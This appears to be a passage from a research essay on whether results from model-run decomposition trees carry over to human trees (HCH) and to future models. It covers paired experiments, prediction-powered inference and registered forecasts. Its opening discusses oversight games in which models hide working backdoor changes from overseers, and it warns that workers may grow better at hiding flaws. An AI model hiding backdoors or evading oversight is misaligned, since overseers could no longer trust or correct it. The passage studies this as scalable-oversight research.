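Three of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied support this view, since overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. The fourth, Backdoor Code, is less discouraging than it first appears. Stronger models succeeded more often because more of their hidden changes worked, but overseers were no more likely to miss a working change made by a stronger model. In debate, however, the overseer's advantage depended on the questions, and neither side improved much on one of the four question sets.

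Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. In the Qwen and Llama families, however, the larger judges' scores depended more on real accuracy and less on similarity to the judge than the smallest judges' scores did. Size made little difference in the Gemma family. Larger judges may therefore score more fairly, while the mistakes they miss become more widely shared among models.

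The experiments with recursive language models and phone-operating agents also give the optimistic view some support, because stronger models made better use of the tree. Current workers make many ordinary mistakes in writing code, passing on details and combining results, which better models could eliminate.

But all these workers were trying to complete the task, so their success is weak evidence about how workers with a reason to mislead would behave. The oversight games did include opponents, but they tested the skills of models playing a role. The case for optimism is therefore strongest for trees meant to produce accurate answers from cooperative workers. It is much weaker for trees meant to supervise the models that run them, because a worker that gets better at finding flaws may also get better at hiding them.

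## Which observations would make the extrapolation trustworthy?

Researchers can test predictions about human trees now by running the same small tree with people and with models. For future models, they can publish predictions in advance and score them once the models exist.

### The same questions for people and models

The most direct way to test whether results from models carry over to people is to give both the same questions and have each answer them alone and in a tree. Suppose the tree has eight workers with fifteen minutes each, like the one for the family's trip, and a person working alone gets the same total of two hours. With 100 questions, the human half of the test would take 400 hours of work, which a small research group could manage.

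The four scores show whether the two trees are equally accurate and whether people and models gain equally from working in a tree. The saved messages show whether the trees fail at the same nodes. Half the trees could use a split written in advance while the others choose their own, which would help distinguish errors in splitting a question from errors in answering its parts.

People and models should get the same instructions, the same limit on message length and the same reference works, preferably about invented facts that neither could already know. Otherwise a difference in the set-up can look like a difference between the workers. *CogArena* (2026), a set of behavioural experiments for AI agents, takes nearly all its human scores from published studies rather than from people doing its own versions of the tasks. In one recognition task, its pictures are probably easier than the original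 photographs, so people would probably beat the published human score. It also sets no deadlines for agents.

Giving some people thirty minutes per node instead of fifteen would show how much their slower reading matters.

People can't forget a question they have already seen, so researchers can use different people for the two conditions or write two versions of each question. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) describes puzzles written in matched pairs, with the same structure and difficulty, so that tests with human and model partners could be compared fairly.

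The human workers also have to do the work themselves. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warned that people hired online were already using language models to write their answers, which makes those answers a poor standard for human work. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) cites estimates that 33% to 46% of such workers did so when summarising texts, and that nearly half carried on secretly after being asked not to. If each worker had a one-in-three chance of using a model, only 4% of eight-person trees would be entirely human. Researchers would probably have to supervise the workers in person.

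### Replacing one level of workers

If the two trees differ, trees that mix people and models can show where the difference arises. Suppose a tree of people gets 60% of the questions right and a tree of models gets 80%. Replacing people with models only at the leaves raises the  score to 63%, only at the middle level to 62%, and only at the top to 75%. The top worker then accounts for 15 points of the 20-point gap.

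In this example the three increases add up to the whole difference. If they added up to only eight points, models would be doing better partly because they were working with other models, perhaps by writing messages that suit each other. Researchers could check this by putting a single level of people into a tree of models.

The top worker both splits the question and combines the answers, so it is worth replacing the worker in one job at a time. For example, a person could write the subquestions and a model could combine the answers.

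A difference at the leaves may just mean that people lack facts, which better reference works could supply. A difference at the top would be more serious for HCH, because the top worker decides what to ask and how to weigh the answers.

Mixed trees could also make deeper tests practical. In the tree with 156 workers, 125 are leaves. If models replaced the people at the leaves, only 31 people would be needed, and an answer would take under eight hours of human work instead of 39. This is reasonable only if tests on small trees have shown that model leaves don't change the result. Some fully human runs would still be necessary, because a difference too small to notice with five leaves might matter with 125.

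The hidden-profile task from psychology comes close to these designs. Each group member receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the group can find the answer only by pooling them. The leadership study put a leader in charge of either three people or three model-run agents, which amounts to replacing one level. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) compares groups of models with groups of people under identical conditions, and with one agent that has all the facts. But the groups discuss the problem freely and the researchers hand out the facts, so nobody has to split a question.

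*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that human teams reliably perform as well as their best member once they know who that is, but that teams of models hold their experts back. The two kinds of team might look alike until one worker knows much more than the rest, so a paired experiment should include some trees with such a worker.

Testing workers one at a time wouldn't reveal this. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) recommends checking simulations of groups against both individual answers and human group experiments not used to build the simulation.

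There is also weak evidence that no single correction will fit every task. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) describes work by Wu and colleagues, who rebuilt procedures designed for teams of online workers, using models instead of people. The results varied widely with the complexity of the task.

### Correcting many model runs with a few human ones

A researcher can run thousands of model trees for the price of a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For trees, the calculation is

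estimate = model average on N tasks + average human-minus-model difference on n paired tasks.

The second part removes the model's bias. If models get 20 points more than people on average, the correction takes 20 points off. The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

Var(model)/N + Var(difference)/n.

With many model runs the first term is tiny, so nearly everything depends on how much the difference varies from task to task.

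Suppose a model-run tree is right on 80% of 1,000 tasks and on 82 of another 100 that a human tree also attempts. In the first case, only the model-run tree is right on 27 of the paired tasks and only the human tree on 6. The average difference is −21 points, so the corrected estimate for people is 59%. The difference has a variance of 0.33 − 0.21² = 0.286, which gives a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of

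√(0.16/1,000 + 0.286/100) = 5.5 points.

The 100 human runs alone give an estimate of 61% with a standard error of 4.9 points, and adding 1,000 model runs makes the estimate less precise.

The model runs do help in the second case, where only the model-run tree is right on 8 tasks and only the human tree is right on 2.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Both trees right | 55 | 74 |
| Only the model-run tree right | 27 | 8 |
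| Only the human tree right | 6 | 2 |
| Both trees wrong | 12 | 16 |
| Standard error, human runs alone | 4.9 points | 4.3 points |
| Standard error, corrected estimate | 5.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Standard error, with the best weight | 4.7 points | 3.1 points |

Model runs are useful here only if the two trees succeed on the same tasks. If both trees were right 76% of the time but their successes were unrelated, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 6.2 points, compared with 4.3 from the human runs alone. Model runs can still help when the trees differ widely in accuracy. If the model-run tree solved every task that the human-run tree solved and another 20%, the standard error would fall from 4.9 points to 4.2.

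The last row of the table uses *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), a refinement that gives the model runs less weight when they predict people badly. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the models. The best weights are about 0.31 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. But researchers have to estimate the weight from the same few human runs, so the refined method can still do worse than human data alone, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch*. For normally distributed results from n paired tasks, it helps only if the correlation between human and model results is at least 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 tasks and 0.24 for 20. Right-or-wrong answers aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide.

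By the rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), model results that explain a given share of the variation in human results reduce the number of human measurements needed by about the same share. That would be roughly 7% in the first case and half in the second.

Savings with simulated participants have so far been closer to the first case. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on moral dilemmas that added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions. The result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone. In another study, with two social surveys and 100 human responses, the improvement was at most 14%.

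Better models may not improve these figures much, because the same person often answers the same question differently on another day. Two human trees could also disagree, which would limit how well any model-run tree could predict either. Running some questions through two separate human trees would show where this limit lies.

Some of the noise comes from the models and is easier to remove. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, recommend running the model several times on each item and averaging the results, and suggest that five to ten runs can make a substantial difference. A researcher could likewise run a tree several times on each task and use the share of successful runs as the prediction for that task.

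Most of the human runs may be better used for the correction than for training the model to imitate people. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found this to be true of human data in survey simulations.

The correction is valid only if the paired tasks are a random sample of the tasks it is meant for, or if researchers adjust for how the paired tasks were chosen. If they pair only tasks short enough for people, they learn how to correct model runs only on short tasks. Nobody can run a human tree ten levels deep, so no sample of human runs can correct ten-level model trees in this way. The method can improve estimates for human trees small enough for people to run, but extending those estimates to HCH requires a separate argument about depth.

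### Predicting how much people gain from a tree

To estimate the human tree gain, both people and models have to answer each paired question alone and in a tree, which gives four results per question. The same formula works with each question's gain in place of its score, but the human data will usually be noisier because a gain combines the chance errors of two results.

Using model results without a correction would be risky even if they were usually right. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which predictions with 90% accuracy biased an estimated effect by about 30%, and the stated 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors depend on the thing under study, for example if a model predicts people much better when they work alone than when they work in a tree.

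Persson and colleagues at Spotify require two conditions for a model's response to a change to stand in for people's. They study A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users, but the same reasoning applies to the choice between a tree and a single worker.

The extrapolation to people is trustworthy only if, once we know how the model did on a question, learning whether people worked alone or in a tree doesn't help us predict whether they were right. This condition would fail if reading long messages used up people's time but didn't hinder the model. The relation between model and human results must also stay the same on the new questions.

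Researchers can test the first condition by fitting the relation on some of the questions that people have already answered, then using it to predict people's results on the rest. If the predictions are too high for people in trees and too low for people working alone, the condition is false. Passing the test doesn't show that the condition will hold for a new kind of tree, and Persson and colleagues conclude that new treatments still need human results. In their data, from headline experiments by the website Upworthy, the uncorrected model effect was 39% of the human effect, although a flexible correction closed the gap.

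A more cautious design avoids both conditions. Researchers randomly assign questions to people working alone or in a tree, and use the model's results only to adjust for how hard each question is. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) explains that poor predictions then don't make the estimate more precise, but they don't bias it either. The gain in precision may be small. In 50 medical trials cited in the paper, adjusting for ordinary background information typically reduced the variance of yes-or-no outcomes by only 5%.

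Results from models can also help researchers choose which experiments to run with people, without any correction. A researcher could try fifty ways of splitting questions with models, then test the best three with people. The main risk is discarding a method that would have worked for people but not for models.

### When a match proves little

Suppose people gain two points from a tree, models gain three, and a researcher reports that the two agree to within ten points. A prediction that trees make no difference would agree just as well. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, show how to detect this before running any models. If people's measured effect is b, with standard error SE, a prediction of no effect passes the usual test of agreement within a margin δ whenever

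|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ.

GPT-4's predictions passed this test on 58 of 156 comparisons from survey experiments, but a prediction of no effect would have passed on 42 of those 58. That leaves 16 comparisons where only GPT-4 passed, compared with 1.6 expected by chance. So GPT-4 had some ability to predict people's responses, but the 58 passes exaggerate it.

The test also needs precise human data, because no independent prediction can pass with a margin below 1.645 times the standard error of the human estimate. In Ought's film-review experiment, adding subclaims raised accuracy by 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 9.4 points if the two sets of claims were independent. With that error, no model's prediction could have passed at a margin of 15 points, and a prediction of no effect would have passed at any margin above about 20.

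A paired experiment should therefore include tasks on which the tree changes people's accuracy by more than the margin. If researchers want agreement to within 10 points, they might choose some tasks on which people gain 15 points and others on which they lose 15. If a model-run tree also gained on the first set and lost on the second, that would be much better evidence than matching an effect close to zero.

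A model can match the direction of a human effect and still get its size wrong. In one experiment that Shao and colleagues repeated with simulated participants, the treatment changed people's beliefs about social norms by 0.351 standard deviations, but changed the beliefs simulated by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 by only 0.065. Models can also overstate effects. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison in which simulations found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none, depending on the model. Multiplying every model gain by one fixed number is therefore unlikely to give the human gain.

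### Forecasts for models that don't exist yet

For future models, the best available evidence would be forecasts that researchers publish before anyone tests the new model. A forecast should specify the tree, the tasks, the budget and the range of results that would count as success. Otherwise, researchers can too easily find a rule that fits once they know the scores.

Suppose today's model scores 50% in a single call and 65% in a tree, and a new model scores 80% in a single call. If trees always add 15 points, the new tree should score 95%. If they always remove 30% of the errors, it should score 86%. If strong models gain nothing from trees, it should score 80%. With 400 questions, the tree's score would have a standard error of two points or less, so we could tell these rules apart.

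To make such a forecast, researchers need to estimate the new model's strength from separate tasks, which also avoids the artefact caused by a noisy baseline. They could forecast parts of the tree as well, such as the error rate at a leaf, the information lost in a handoff and how often a worker notices a wrong subanswer that the researchers planted. If the overall forecast failed, these measurements would help explain why.

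Forecasts of this kind have worked fairly well for models without trees. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that registered predictions were reasonably accurate for models released later. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used earlier models to estimate the best scores attainable with a given amount of training computation. When tested on later models, the estimates held up well on four of six tasks, but the best attainable scores in mathematics kept rising. So even without a tree, a rule that works on most tasks can fail on one where progress is fast.

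Nobody seems to have published a comparable forecast of tree gain for an unreleased model. The closest thing is Kim and colleagues' check of their 45% rule, which scored 15 out of 16 on benchmarks they had already used. Yang and Shi simulated a check of the same size. A score that good occurred in 4% of the simulations when gains fell with model strength and in 1% when they didn't. So the result favours the rule by about four to one, but would be surprising either way.

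The forecasts should cover models from several developers and tasks from several subjects. Before their registered test, Yang and Shi calculated that 18 combinations of model and subject would give them a 94% chance of detecting a moderately steep decline. But they didn't account for some models being better suited to particular subjects, which is partly why the test was inconclusive. A forecasting rule also needs to succeed many times, because one that fails for a quarter of new models would still be right three times in a row 42% of the time, but ten times in a row only 6% of the time.

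Matching the token budget requires deciding which tokens to count. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Counting both would mostly have penalised a team for rereading the same instructions, so they counted only the tokens the agents wrote. Either choice is defensible, but researchers who choose after seeing the results can change which system wins.

One baseline should be a vote over several separate calls. *PACE* (2026) treats reported gains from teams of models as untested hypotheses when the comparison lacked matched resources or a baseline of agents that don't communicate. Yang and Shi cite a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a vote over five attempts, while costing up to ten times as much.

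Finally, the tasks must be hard enough for the new model to gain from decomposition. In Yang and Shi's test, the single agent already did well in most combinations, and even a model with four billion parameters scored 94.7% on one subject. Tasks with adjustable length, such as checking a ledger, are more useful because researchers can extend them until a single call fails. The test set should also include problems that nobody has split before, since a longer ledger requires more workers but not a new way to divide the work.

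### What would raise or lower confidence

| Inference | Raises confidence | Lowers confidence | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trees: accuracy | Both trees succeed on the same questions | Averages match, but on different questions | None for trees; simulated schoolchildren gave the worse result |
| Human trees: gain | Both kinds of worker gain, or lose, on the same kinds of task | Models gain where people lose | None with the same tree |
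| Human trees: workers | Replacing any one level changes little | Replacing the top worker changes a lot | A leader with human or model followers, but no tree |
| HCH | A correction from small human trees still works on larger ones | The gap between people and models grows with depth | None |
| Future models: gain | Registered forecasts hold for several developers' new models | Forecasts keep missing in the same direction | Registered forecasts only for models without trees |
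| Future models: need for a tree | The tree beats a single call and a vote at the same budget | A vote does as well | Votes usually beat automatically designed teams |
| Future models: checking | Newer workers catch more planted errors | Newer workers miss the same errors as each other | Mixed results outside trees |

The evidence on simulated schoolchildren should lower confidence in predictions for human trees only somewhat, because those models were simulating people with less knowledge and the work wasn't organized as a decomposition tree. An experiment with a shared handbook and no role-play could easily give better results.

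The growing overlap between different models' mistakes is the more worrying result for future models. Workers could become worse at catching each other's remaining errors even if a forecast of average accuracy proved correct. Researchers who want to use a tree for supervision should therefore also register a forecast of how often workers will catch planted errors, and treat a failure of that forecast as seriously as a failure to predict the tree's overall score.
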